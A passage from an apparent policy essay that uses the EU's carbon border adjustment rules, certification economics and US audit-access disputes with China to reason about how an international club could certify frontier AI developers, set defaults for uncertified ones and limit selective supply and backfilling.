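A mistake in a default affects every exporter who relies on it. In July 2026 the Commission corrected its tables retroactively because officials had copied some numbers wrongly, including those for Taiwanese stainless steel, and had left out values for certain goods from Albania, Zambia, Zimbabwe and other countries. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026) records that importers of those goods had to use values at least as high as the missing ones, though often the exporters were not at fault. The Commission must also revise a default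 if reliable data show that it is too high or too low, but exporters have a reason to send only evidence that it is too high. Several governments, including India's and China's, object to the whole mechanism as protectionist or discriminatory.

### What verification is worth to a steel plant

As an invented example, suppose a plant emits 1.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the default including the mark-up is 2.2, and carbon costs €75 a tonne. Suppose also that the plant has paid no carbon price at home, since the EU would deduct it, and that CBAM is fully phased in, which should happen in 2034. Until then, the EU gives its own producers some free allowances and reduces the charge on imports to match.

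The importer pays 1.2 × €75 = €90 per tonne of steel with verified data and 2.2 × €75 = €165 without it. Verification saves €75 per tonne, whereas an error just inside the 5 per cent threshold would change the bill by only €4.50 per tonne.

Verification also gives the plant a reason to cut its emissions. If a verified plant cuts them from 1.2 to 1.0 tonnes, its customer saves another €15 per tonne, whereas the same cut at an unverified plant saves nothing. A dirtier plant might reasonably avoid verification. If it emits 2.5 tonnes, accurate data would raise the charge to €187.50, which is more than the default.

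Small exporters may also stay out because verification would cost them more than it saves. If monitoring and verification cost the 1.2-tonne plant €30,000 a year, again an invented figure, it has to sell 400 tonnes a year to the EU to break even. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) gives real thresholds of about this size. For flat steel, the default may be cheaper for a firm that exports less than 550 tonnes a year in 2026, or less than 350 tonnes in 2034. So a lack of verified data doesn't show that a plant is dirty, and an AI authority should be equally careful about what it infers from a small developer's missing certificate.

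### A default that rises as cleaner firms leave

CBAM's defaults stay fixed until the Commission revises them. *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (Cicala, Hémous and Olsen, 2023) analyzes a default that rises automatically whenever a clean firm gets certified. In its model, the government knows how much an industry pollutes in total but not how much each firm contributes. A firm can pay for verification and then pay tax on its own emissions. Otherwise, it pays tax based on the average emissions rate of uncertified firms.

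In a simple version, each firm makes one unit of output. If the tax per unit of emissions is τ, certification costs *F*, and the average emissions of uncertified firms are *m*, a firm with emissions *e* certifies when

τ*e* + *F* < τ*m*

Suppose there are five firms with emissions of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The tax is 1 and certification costs 0.6. The first default is 3, the average of all five.

| Round | Uncertified at the start | Default | Cheapest uncertified firm's cost with a certificate | Firms that certify |
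|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.6 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | None |

In round 1, firm 2 would pay 2.6 with a certificate, which is less than the default of 3, so it certifies along with firm 1. Firm 3 would pay 3.6 and stays out. Once firms 1 and 2 certify, the default rises to 4, the average of the remaining firms, and firm 3 now saves 0.4 by certifying. That raises the default to 4.5. Firm 4 would pay 4.6 with a certificate, so it stays out with firm 5 and the process stops.

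Economists call this unravelling. The government can start without knowing anything about individual firms. It subtracts the emissions of certified firms from the total, divides the rest among the uncertified firms and announces a new default. If certification were free, the process would continue until only the dirtiest firm was uncertified, and the government could work out that firm's emissions too.

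A fixed default gives a worse result. If the government left it at 3, firms 3, 4 and 5 would all stay out and pay 3 each, although they emit 4 on average. A 30 per cent mark-up would raise the default to 3.9, enough to make firm 3 certify, but firms 4 and 5 would still pay less than the damage they cause. A large enough mark-up can therefore achieve much of what a rising default would.

Certification doesn't change the total tax in the example. The five firms pay 15 before it starts (5 × 3) and 15 afterwards (1 + 2 + 3 + 4.5 + 4.5), and three of them also spend 0.6 each on certificates. Society benefits because clean firms then face a lower tax and expand, dirty firms shrink, and certified firms have a reason to cut their emissions.

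Cicala and colleagues conclude from this that too many firms may certify. Firm 3 saves 0.4 by certifying, but firms 4 and 5 together pay 1 more. Because part of firm 3's gain is tax that others now pay, the best policy in the model charges firms a fee for certifying. I would not apply this to frontier AI, where an audit may uncover a danger nobody knew about and so benefit many people besides the developer.

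The model also shows how much the government loses because firms 4 and 5 stay out. For small taxes, and before counting the cost of certificates, a voluntary scheme achieves a share of the possible benefit roughly equal to the variance of the rates firms pay divided by the variance of their true emissions. In the example the two variances are 1.9 and 2, so the scheme gets about 95 per cent of the benefit even though it treats the two dirtiest firms alike.

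Cicala and colleagues apply the model to methane from oil and gas wells in the Permian basin, in Texas and New Mexico. They estimate that a tax on output, based on average emissions, would cut methane by about 4 per cent, while a tax on each site's actual emissions would cut it by 80 per cent. Wells differ enormously in how much they leak, so clean sites gain a lot from certification, and a voluntary scheme would probably lead nearly every site to certify. This result assumes one country that can tax every well. With international trade, backfilling by uncertified producers would undo some of the gain.

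### Early evidence from exporters

The best test so far of whether foreign companies respond to CBAM is *Cross-Border Carbon Pricing, Decarbonization, and Emissions Disclosure* (En and Raney, 2026), a preliminary draft dated 30 July 2026. It covers 2,664 listed companies in 12 countries outside the EU between 2018 and 2025, with more than half of the observations from China. It compares companies that had exported at least one product of a type covered by CBAM before the law passed with companies from the same countries and industries that had exported none.

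En and Raney compared how the two groups changed after 2022, by which time the main features of CBAM were clear. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general rise in energy prices. Emissions per dollar of revenue fell by about 9.8 per cent more among the exporters than among the controls. The fall was generally larger for exporters with more visible trade with the EU.

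The pattern fits the unravelling model fairly well. En and Raney split exporters at a threshold of 1.1 times the average emissions intensity of exporters in their country, to imitate a default with the 2026 mark-up. Exporters below the threshold reduced their emissions intensity, while those above it showed no significant change. Exporters that had not previously published their emissions were 13.2 percentage points more likely than similar controls to start doing so, and most of the extra disclosures came from companies below the threshold.

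This result suggests that the prospect of a default can change how foreign companies behave before anyone has to pay, but the companies that responded were the ones with the least to fix. An AI safety scheme that improved only careful developers would miss most of the danger, unless its default also restricted what careless ones could do.

Companies that had already published their emissions cut their emissions intensity by about 16.1 per cent relative to controls, while the others showed no significant fall. Companies with measurement systems in place may find it easier to prove an improvement, and so have more reason to make one. The difference may also reflect better data, because the database relies on modelled estimates for companies that publish nothing. En and Raney checked some of the estimates against satellite and sensor data and couldn't rule this out.

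The study has other limitations. Its data end in 2025, before the charge applied. It counts companies that exported the relevant products anywhere, because the shipping records don't reliably show which goods went to the EU. The main result also assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and it holds only if that assumption is close to true.

The source of the reduction is also a little puzzling. Most of it came from purchased electricity, and the fall in direct emissions was not statistically significant for exporters as a whole. Yet for steel and aluminium, CBAM charges only for direct emissions. Companies can change their electricity supply faster than they can rebuild a furnace, so the reduction could be an early response to customers' questions about emissions in general. It could also have causes unrelated to CBAM. But the figures cover whole companies,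 so selective supply, where an exporter sends its cleanest steel to Europe, couldn't have produced the fall on its own.

### Why AI can't have a carbon-style charge

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it, so the EU can charge by the tonne. AI safety has no equivalent unit. One developer might protect its model weights well but have safeguards that are easy to bypass, while another has strong safeguards but poorly protected weights. An authority could combine the two into a score, but which developer looked safer would depend on how much importance the authority gave each.

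An authority also couldn't calculate the rising default in the unravelling model, because it would need to know the total risk from all developers. Suppose the fifth firm in the example emitted 100 instead of 5. The first default would be 22, and the other four firms would certify at once to avoid paying for that much. An AI authority would want this result if one developer were far more dangerous than the rest. But the government in the model knows the total, which includes the 100, even if it doesn't know which firm emitted it. The risk from a dangerous AI developer may not show up in any statistic until something goes wrong.

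Another problem is that a charge still lets the product in. This is acceptable for steel because one plant's emissions add only slightly to a problem that builds up over decades. A single AI failure might be catastrophic. Suppose an uncertified model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing €1 trillion of damage. A charge equal to the expected harm would be €100 million a year. If the true chance were ten times higher, the right charge would be €1 billion, and if it were ten times lower, €10 million. Nobody can currently estimate such a risk to within a factor of ten. The charge also wouldn't make the model safer unless the developer could lower the charge by improving the model.

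The finding that treating the two worst firms alike does little harm doesn't carry over to AI, where the difference between the worst developer and the second worst might matter more than all the other differences between developers put together.

A charge could still work for harms that are small, frequent and easy to count, such as scams that people report to the police. For the most dangerous capabilities, an authority needs a default that limits exposure.

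### Exclusion

The simplest default is to keep uncertified developers out of the market. This gives every developer that values access a strong reason to apply, and it doesn't require the authority to put a monetary value on danger.

Shutting uncertified developers out of a market creates a problem that CBAM doesn't have. An accurate carbon certificate is no use to a very dirty plant, because it records the plant's high emissions. But a pass-or-fail safety certificate is extremely valuable to a careless developer that passes by mistake. If a developer expects to earn €500 million in a market and the audit costs €1 million, it is worth applying with any chance of success above 0.2 per cent. Careless developers will therefore apply alongside careful ones, and the authority can infer almost nothing from the decision to apply.

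Repeated attempts make it more likely that a careless developer will be certified. If an audit wrongly passes such a developer 20 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, the developer has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five tries (1 − 0.8⁵). An authority that excludes uncertified developers should limit how often they can apply, show each new team of auditors the earlier results, and penalise companies that mislead auditors.

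Exclusion also harms careful developers if there aren't enough auditors. An importer that can't find a carbon verifier pays more for its steel, which is tolerable, but a developer that can't find an auditor would lose the whole market, perhaps for longer than its model stays competitive. If the authority is responsible for the shortage, it could give temporary, conditional access to developers that applied on time.

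Like other access rules, exclusion does little about downloadable weights that people already have.

### Limits on use

An authority could instead let uncertified developers sell their models for some purposes. It might ban the models from hospitals, power grids and government offices, and bar companies from using them as agents that spend money or run code without supervision, but still allow uses such as translating a letter. The US aviation authority similarly let Mexico's airlines continue their existing flights but not add new ones.

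Such limits are easiest to enforce on businesses, which keep records and have something to lose. They are also better at preventing accidents than deliberate misuse. Barring a hospital from using an uncertified chatbot, for example, doesn't stop the chatbot from helping someone design a cyber attack. Protecting against misuse would require limits on the service itself, such as identity checks for customers or a ban on certain features. The authority would have to trust the uncertified developer to apply these limits or make a local host do it.

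### Extra testing

The authority could also run cheap automated tests on uncertified models without the developers' help. These tests would reveal some dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but nothing about the developers' internal models or the security of the weights.

If this testing were free, developers would have less reason to apply for a certificate. An authority should probably charge for the testing and restrict the model in any areas it couldn't test.

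The authority could set those restrictions much as CBAM treats ingredients of unknown origin, by assuming the worst about anything the developer hasn't shown. If a developer refused to provide a version of its model without safeguards, the authority would assume the model was as capable as the best on the market. If the developer kept its security plans secret, the authority would assume that a skilled thief could take the weights. The developer could then replace these assumptions with evidence one at a time, much as a steel plant can use verified figures for some ingredients and defaults for others. It might start with its safeguards, which outsiders can test in weeks, and leave a security audit until later.

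Under this approach, the authority must decide what each assumption implies, such as which uses to forbid if the weights might already have been stolen, but it doesn't need a single measure of safety. Some careful developers would also lose access to valuable uses because they kept information secret, even if they had good reasons to.

### Liability

The authority could also let uncertified developers in but make someone pay for any harm. A foreign developer with no local property might ignore a court judgment, so the authority could require a deposit or insurance, or make the local seller responsible. The seller would then have a reason to ask the developer for protection. Neder describes a similar arrangement under CBAM, where importers may use contracts to pass the cost of failed verification back to their suppliers, and may ask for cash deposits or bank guarantees.

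Insurers and sellers might notice risks that an authority had missed, since they would lose money by ignoring them. But liability is weakest against the worst outcomes. A €200 million deposit would cover 0.02 per cent of €1 trillion in damage. A developer that would go bankrupt long before paying the full amount has no financial reason to care about the rest. Victims would also have to prove which model caused the harm.

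### Choosing between them

The default should probably depend on what is known about the model's abilities. Exclusion is easiest to justify when a model may be near the frontier and no outsider has been able to test it properly, because wrongly accepting it could be disastrous. If independent tests show that a model is well behind the leaders, limits on use and a deposit would be enough for most purposes and would cost a careful developer much less than losing the market. Criminals can still use a weaker model to cause harm, so the authority would have to keep testing it as better tools became available.

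Whatever default the authority chooses, it should start with a mild version and announce in advance when it will become stricter. Auditors need time to train, and developers need time to prepare their records. The Commission's December 2025 rules gave importers this kind of notice by setting both the mark-up that applied the following month and the much higher one for 2028.

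## Free-riding by developers and by governments

An importing country can decide who sells in its own market, but much of the danger it worries about comes from outside that market. A certified developer may sell a model with strong safeguards inside the club and one with weaker safeguards everywhere else (selective supply). Uncertified developers may expand in countries outside the club (backfilling). A government may also leave AI unregulated because its best companies already have certificates from abroad. Europe's carbon border charge, CBAM, has raised the first two worries, and lawmakers spent most of 2026 arguing over how to amend it.

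### Clean steel for Europe

Suppose a country makes 100 million tonnes of steel a year, 20 million of them in clean plants, and sells 10 million to the EU. If it fills the EU orders from the clean plants, importers pay a low carbon charge even though no plant has changed how it makes steel. Carbon policy specialists call this resource shuffling. The supply of clean steel limits it. If the EU bought 40 million tonnes, at least half would have to come from dirtier plants.

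Exporters may not even need a clean plant to sell goods that count as low-carbon. Sandbag's *Strengthening the CBAM by Default* (2025), a brief from a climate policy group, notes that the EU's method treated scrap metal as having no emissions. A steel or aluminium maker could therefore put more scrap into products for Europe and less into the rest. Some companies already market aluminium ingots made from 75 per cent used scrap as equal in quality to new metal. A cement maker could send Europe a blend in which industrial residues replace some of the clinker, a very carbon-intensive ingredient, and sell ordinary cement at home. Where emissions from electricity are counted, a factory could sign a contract with an existing wind farm, leaving the fossil power to other customers.

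The brief shows that exporters could do this, but not how many do. The EU's weighted-average rule should also make it harder for a single plant to favour European buyers, but a company with two plants can still export to Europe from the cleaner one.

### Charging everyone the national average

Sandbag proposes applying a default value to every exporter, instead of using plant data, where shuffling is easy. If the charge on all steel from a country is based on that country's average emissions, it is the same whichever plant supplies Europe. Sandbag adds that factories could keep their data private, and that the EU could set defaults at the true average because dirty plants would no longer be able to hide their higher emissions by choosing the default. It also notes that until mid-2024, when importers could report either actual data or defaults, only 5 per cent used actual data. Importers weren't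 paying a charge then, so the low share probably reflects the paperwork involved more than what they would choose now.

The drawback of a default for everyone is that a plant gains almost nothing by cutting its own emissions. In the earlier invented example, a verified plant that cut 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel saved its customer €15. If that plant makes 2 per cent of the country's steel, the same cut lowers the national average by only 0.004 tonnes, which is worth 30 cents, and every other exporter in the country gets the same benefit. Only the government can make the whole industry cut together, so the default puts the pressure on governments, much as a regime finding does.

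Sandbag's *Our position on the Commission's legislative proposal amending the CBAM* made the idea voluntary. A country could opt in to defaults for all its exporters of a product, and in return the EU would drop the mark-up. I doubt this would attract the right countries. A country with no clean plants to reserve for European orders would be happy to join. But suppose another country averages 2.0 tonnes of carbon per tonne of steel and can fill its European orders from plants that emit 1.2. At €75 a tonne of carbon, its exporters' customers would pay €90 per tonne of steel with plant data and €150 under the opt-in. Its government would agree only if avoiding verification were worth more than €60 per tonne of steel.

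Judging a whole country would weaken each firm's incentives much less in AI than in steel, where a plant may be one of hundreds. In a country with three frontier developers, each one's conduct would weigh heavily in any finding about the country, and each would have a good reason to complain about the other two.

### The EU's narrower plan

The European Commission decided to keep using plant data but to let itself demand more proof when it suspects abuse. One concern in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) is that countries may redirect low-emission goods to the EU "in the absence of efforts to decarbonise the entirety of their production".

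Under the proposal, the Commission would monitor customs records and importers' declarations. If it found enough evidence of a high risk of abuse for one product from one country, it would have three months to adopt special rules for that product from that country. Importers who wanted to use plant data would then have to show that no abuse had taken place. The proposal only implies the penalty for failing to do so, but National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), a law firm's summary, states that the Commission could require default values unless the importer supplied better documents.

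The Commission also wanted to count the emissions behind factory offcuts, but not those behind scrap from used products, because it feared discouraging recycling. Exporters could therefore still steer that scrap towards Europe.

An accused company may find it difficult to prove its innocence. The proposal defines an abusive practice as one that "unduly" avoids paying the charge, which leaves the Commission a lot of discretion. A steelmaker accused of shuffling would presumably have to give evidence about steel it never sold to Europe, which goes well beyond what a verifier of European exports normally needs.

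The proposal is close to becoming law. EU finance ministers backed a version on 12 June 2026 without the support of Slovakia, Romania, Latvia and Estonia, according to Agence Europe's *Political agreement in principle in EU Council on extending CBAM* (2026). Three days earlier, the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) listed the remaining disputes as the range of products, emergency exemptions and the treatment of the EU's remote territories, so the rules on plant data don't seem to have been the obstacle. SteelRadar, a trade news site, reported that the text classed shuffling as an abusive practice and applied defaults where importers couldn't provide enough evidence.

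The European Parliament adopted its own position in September by 464 votes to 50, with 159 abstentions, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Il Parlamento europeo rafforza la Cbam sui prodotti a valle*. Parliament and Council negotiators reached a provisional deal on 1 December. It gives the Commission ways to tighten enforcement against abusive practices, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026), while EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) mentions better traceability. Neither article reports whether the fallback to default values survived the negotiations. Both institutions still have to adopt the deal formally.

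### An AI developer doesn't run out of the clean version

Selective supply is easier in AI than in steel. A developer can offer two versions of a hosted model from the same weights by switching off a filter for users in certain countries, and it can serve any number of customers with either. A bigger club therefore wouldn't use up the supply of the filtered version, whereas a bigger EU order would use up the clean steel. X took a similar approach after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, saying it would block some image requests only in places where the images were illegal.

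Cheap copying can also help the club, because a developer that has built a safeguard can use it everywhere at little extra cost, unless customers elsewhere dislike it. A developer will lose hardly any business by using a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, but it might lose a lot by requiring identity checks or using a filter that also blocks legitimate security research.

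If a developer sells the version of its model with safeguards only inside the club, an attacker abroad can still use the version with fewer safeguards. The importing country therefore has to decide how much of the developer's business the certificate should cover.

| Certificate covers | Still uncovered |
|---|---|
| The version sold in the club | Looser versions sold elsewhere, published weights, internal models |
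| Every released version of the model | The developer's other models, including internal ones |
| Everything the developer trains and releases | Other companies' models |

A sensible rule would match the scope of the certificate to the reach of the harm. Bad medical advice mostly hurts the person who asked for it, so the authority can test the local version and leave other countries to protect their own patients. For cyber attacks, biological weapons and the theft of model weights, the certificate should cover the whole company. The developer wouldn't have to follow the club's rules on privacy or political speech outside the club. Even so, some governments would complain that the club was legislating for them, as they did when the United States made shrimp imports depend on how foreign boats fished.

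A company-wide certificate should cover all companies under common control. Otherwise a developer could license its weights to a sister company, which could then sell a version without safeguards. The developer should also have to report anyone outside that group who receives the weights.

A developer might apply for a certificate for its hosted service, which has good filters, while also publishing the same model's weights for download. The authority should treat the download as the least guarded version the developer offers, because anyone can get it, including people in the club.

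An AI authority could check what a developer supplies abroad more easily than the EU can check a steel plant's exports. European officials can't readily find out what steel a plant sends to Vietnam, but an AI authority can open a customer account there and compare the model's answers with those it gets at home. If the developer has promised the same safeguards everywhere, a few hundred test requests a month would probably expose a crude breach. The authority would still need auditors for the developer's internal models.

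### A regime can favour one set of users too

A home regulator has power over every version a company sells, so it is better placed than a foreign one to stop selective supply. But whether it does so depends on what its laws cover, and governments often treat exports and home use differently.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt developers that don't offer them there. A Chinese company could comply fully at home and have no obligations under the rules for a service it sold only abroad. Similarly, many EU countries have let manufacturers export pesticides that European farmers may not use. Certifying a national regime based on how well the government protects its own residents could therefore admit products that the government never checks.

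A government can also be stricter about exports than about use at home. The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 restricted foreigners' access to two models but not Americans'. A country that controlled exports strictly and home use loosely would look like a safe supplier, but its residents could still use models without safeguards to attack people elsewhere.

Certifying a national regime prevents selective supply only if assessors check that the home rules apply to exports, home use and internal models alike. Where a country has only a few frontier developers, it might be simpler to put that requirement in each company's certificate. The home regulator would be better placed to check compliance where a country has many developers, or where a developer won't let foreigners see its internal models.

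### Backfilling and Brazilian steel

Selective supply concerns companies that have a certificate. Backfilling is about the ones that don't, and an honest certificate can make it worse.

In the international part of their paper, Cicala and colleagues study foreign firms that face the same choice between certifying and paying the default, but only for goods they send to the taxing country. The firms pay nothing on what they sell at home or to other countries.

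When a clean firm certifies, it pays less tax on its exports and sends more of its output to the taxing country. That reduces supply in the firm's own country, so the price there rises and dirtier firms expand to serve the buyers left behind.

An invented example shows how this can increase total emissions. A country has two plants that each make 100 tonnes of steel. The clean plant emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and the dirty one emits 3. Under an ordinary border charge, the clean plant exports 40 tonnes and sells 60 at home, while the dirty plant sells everything at home. Then the clean plant gets certified and exports 70 tonnes.

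1. The home market loses 30 tonnes. The dirty plant makes 20 tonnes more, which adds 60 tonnes of emissions, and buyers do without the other 10.
2. In the importing country, the extra 30 tonnes replace 20 tonnes of local steel that would have emitted 1.5 tonnes each, which saves 30. The remaining 10 tonnes are extra consumption.
3. Total emissions rise by 30 tonnes, although every figure on the certificate is correct.

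Certification still gives the clean plant a reason to improve. If it cut its rate from 1 to 0.7, it would save 30 tonnes across its 100 tonnes of output and cancel the increase. Certification's overall effect therefore depends on how much certified firms improve and how much uncertified ones expand.

Cicala and colleagues estimate the effects for steel trade between Brazil, a major exporter, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They find that the best possible certification programme would achieve nearly three-quarters of the welfare gains of a global carbon tax, even though it would tax only imports. But it would have to restrict which firms could opt in. Without restrictions, it would do slightly worse than a border charge that taxes every tonne at the same rate.

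The estimates cover one product and one exporter, and they rely on formulas that approximate welfare using a few quantities, such as the spread of emissions between plants. Still, the result raises a concern for Europe, because CBAM lets any plant use verified figures. CBAM differs slightly from the open programme in the paper because it has fixed defaults and mark-ups. Sandbag and Cicala and colleagues have different concerns, but both would limit the use of individual data.

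### How much of this carries over to AI

A steel plant that exports more usually has less to sell at home, but an AI developer can win customers in the club without abandoning customers elsewhere. It may run short of chips for a while, though this doesn't limit the use of a published model. The main cause of backfilling in the Brazilian case is therefore much weaker in AI. An authority shouldn't refuse to certify careful developers for fear of what uncertified ones will do, even though the steel result might suggest refusing.

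The certificate's own conditions could cause backfilling, though. If a company-wide certificate makes a developer apply strict safeguards in every country, some customers outside the club may switch to a less careful rival. The developer has to weigh that loss against the value of the club's market. Suppose it would earn *M* in the club, audits and safeguards would cost *K*, and it would lose *L* in profits elsewhere. A certificate for the local version is worth having if

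*M* > *K*

while a company-wide certificate is worth having only if

*M* > *K* + *L*

Suppose a developer would earn €500 million in the club, with compliance costs of €50 million, and earns €2 billion elsewhere. If certification drives away a fifth of its business elsewhere, the developer loses €400 million but still gains €50 million overall. If it drives away a quarter, the developer loses €500 million and is better off without the certificate. The authority would have no influence over the safeguards of a developer that declined certification for this reason, inside the club or elsewhere.

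The strictest certificate will therefore attract fewer developers, mainly those that sell a lot in the club. A company like DeepSeek, with a huge home market, might reasonably decline. The authority can reduce *L* by limiting its worldwide demands to safeguards that ordinary customers rarely notice, such as protecting the weights and refusing help with biological weapons. This is another reason to match the certificate to harms that cross borders.

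A dirty steel plant does damage in proportion to its output, but an attacker needs access to only one dangerous model, so it makes little difference whether that model has 2 per cent of the market or 20. Extra sales by an uncertified developer still matter because they pay for chips and staff. A careless developer that takes over the markets outside the club could afford to train a more capable model the next year. Chip controls would address that more directly than certificates can.

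Certifying a whole national regime limits backfilling somewhat better than certifying individual developers. National rules bind every developer in the country, so a careful company doesn't lose home customers to a careless domestic rival. In the steel example, a national carbon price would have discouraged the dirty plant from expanding. Foreign companies can still enter the market, which is one reason Trager and colleagues propose that certified states close their markets to uncertified ones. If the only large uncertified country has strong developers, neither design stops them from supplying everyone outside the club of certified states.

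### A government whose best firms already have access

Certifying developers one by one can also weaken a government's reasons to regulate. Suppose a country's five AI developers could earn €100 million, €40 million, €10 million, €5 million and €5 million a year in the club. Under a regime finding, the country's industry would gain all €160 million in sales if the government set up a good regulator. If the two largest companies can get their own certificates, only €20 million still depends on the government. Those two companies are also likely to have the most influence over ministers, and they would no longer need the government to set up a regulator.

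The two certified developers might even prefer things to stay that way, since the other three can't join them without paying for audits. Foreign auditors would be checking the country's largest developers at no cost to its taxpayers. If the certificates cover whole companies, the government's own residents get much of the benefit. The government could rationally decide that it needn't do more.

Certifying individual companies leaves out developers that sell only at home, start-ups that nobody has audited, and companies that applied for a certificate and failed. These developers can be dangerous too, and foreign authorities have little power over them. A finding on the whole national regime is clearly better here, because the country's industry gets nothing until its government can supervise all of its developers.

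The EU's proposal contains a small deal of this kind for electricity. To join its electricity market to the EU's, a neighbouring country would have to adopt all the EU's market rules. The European Commission could then agree timetables for exempting the country's electricity from CBAM and for introducing a carbon price on its power sector equivalent to the EU's. An individual power company cannot earn the exemption by generating clean electricity. The deal appeals to neighbours because they want access to the European grid, and it would be much less persuasive to a country that could manage without that access.

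### Whether successful exporters want rules at home

Companies may become more interested in regulation once they have access, although the case against developer certification assumes they lose interest. A developer that has paid for safeguards and audits might want its domestic rivals to pay for them too, and it can show ministers that a company can meet strict rules and still make money.

The best-known evidence comes from *Trading Up* (1995), in which the political scientist David Vogel describes how German carmakers came to support stricter exhaust standards in Europe in the 1980s. They sold many cars in the United States, where the rules were already strict, so they knew how to build cars that complied. Their French and Italian competitors sold mostly smaller cars in Europe and would have found new rules more expensive. Vogel named this pattern the "California effect", after the state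 with the strictest American standards. Many German voters also wanted action because they were alarmed about dying forests, so exporters weren't the only cause.

American regulators had judged the cars and had not judged the German government, so access for individual products doesn't always remove the pressure for rules at home. The carmakers had enough reason to support domestic rules because they had already paid to develop the cleaner version, whether or not they sold it to everyone. An AI developer with a certificate for only the version it offers in the club might similarly support domestic rules, if building the safeguards had been the expensive part.

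Carbon pricing offers weaker evidence. China added steel, cement and aluminium to its national carbon market in 2025, after the EU had adopted its carbon border levy, CBAM. But China had planned the expansion for years, and because the EU deducts carbon prices that exporters have paid at home, the Chinese government could collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. An AI club could copy this deduction by accepting a competent home regulator's audit in place of its own. Certified developers would then have a reason to lobby their government to build a regulator, since it would save them the cost of a second audit.

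But a national rating can give companies a reason to help their government improve its oversight. The airline Volaris promised to help Mexico's authorities regain the country's safety rating when every Mexican airline's growth depended on it. If the American authorities had cleared Volaris separately, it would have had much less reason to care how many inspectors the Mexican government employed.

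The difference probably lies in where certified companies face competition. German carmakers were competing in Europe against firms that stricter rules would hurt more. A certified AI developer that competes at home with cheaper, careless rivals is in a similar position and may well come to support regulation. One that dominates its home market, or earns most of its money abroad, has little to gain from new rules at home and will probably lobby its government less often once it is certified.

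## When a government can block or override a developer's certificate

Judging developer A separately from South's government makes sense only if A controls its own records and models. The importing country would notice if the government kept foreign auditors out, but it might never learn of a secret order to weaken a filter for foreign users after the audit, and A's certificate would still look valid.

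AI has little experience of either problem, but American securities law has dealt with blocked inspections and European data law with overriding orders.

### Chinese audits that American inspectors couldn't check

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must publish audited accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit them, including firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. Authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong had always obstructed these inspections. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB says it can’t inspect firms in China, Hong Kong*, Chinese officials said the board could see audit papers through cooperative agreements, but kept obstructing access in practice.

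Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* gives the legal test as whether the board cannot inspect a jurisdiction's audit firms completely "because of a position taken" by an authority there. An audit firm's own refusal would not meet that test. If the board made the same finding three years in a row, American regulators would ban trading in the shares of companies that used those firms.

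PCAOB (2021) reported on 16 December that it could not fully inspect or investigate any firm headquartered in mainland China or Hong Kong. It had not found fault with any particular audit or judged China's accounting rules. By December 2022, the list of companies at risk had reached 173, including Alibaba and Baidu, according to China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*. None of these companies could order the Chinese government to open the files. They could hire an audit firm based elsewhere, but most of the work of auditing a Chinese company has to happen in China.

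In August 2022 the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that met three conditions. The board alone would choose which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine. Its inspectors would see complete working papers and keep what they needed, and they could question anyone involved in the audits.

The board then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. It deliberately chose the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. As a further test, it asked for two batches of documents on fixed dates. Both arrived, and on 15 December 2022 the board withdrew its finding. PCAOB (2022) credits the law for this change. The board has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports the claim, because China had refused for years and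 gave way once a trading ban was approaching.

The inspections mattered because they found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits covered by the board's 2023 reports. The results show that nobody had been checking Chinese auditors, but not that those auditors were unusually bad, since the board had noted earlier that first inspections in other countries tend to find similar problems.

The success may also have been narrower than it looked. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A government can open its records more comfortably once the most sensitive ones are no longer subject to inspection. The board also has to decide every year whether it still has access, and Congress has since cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

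### A finding about access for AI

A finding of this kind is easier to make than a full regime finding because assessors only need to know whether they can carry out inspections, not whether the country's laws are adequate or its regulator is competent. The government can also reverse the finding within months by letting them in, whereas Mexico needed more than two years to rebuild its aviation oversight.

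An AI authority could adapt the board's conditions by insisting that its auditors choose which models and incidents to examine, see complete training and release records, and interview any employee. If a government prevented this, the authority would stop giving any developer in that country certificates that depend on such access. This would hurt careful developers as well as careless ones, but the authority would not be accusing them of anything.

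A government can't block all outside testing, though. American evaluators, for example, were able to test DeepSeek's published weights. If a certifier finds that a government has blocked access, it should therefore narrow what the certificate covers but keep any test results that outsiders have already obtained.

Governments already have laws that could stop an AI audit. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, and China's secrecy laws are broad enough to make a company nervous about showing a foreign auditor anything. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if it happens inside the country. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, read literally, also applied to foreign governments' testers. So an American developer could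 be as closed to a European or Asian authority as a Chinese one, at least for a few weeks.

It would also have less leverage than the accounting board had. The threat to 173 listings mattered to Beijing because Chinese companies badly wanted American investors' money. A company that gives away its model's weights may earn nothing from the foreign businesses that use the model. Airbnb and DoorDash, two American companies that run Chinese models, told Congress they had paid no Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

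### Developers with reasons of their own to refuse

Developers may welcome a law that keeps auditors out, because the methods behind a frontier model are most of what makes the company valuable. A rival who learned those methods could use them to build a competing product, which it couldn't do with the confidential working papers from a financial audit.

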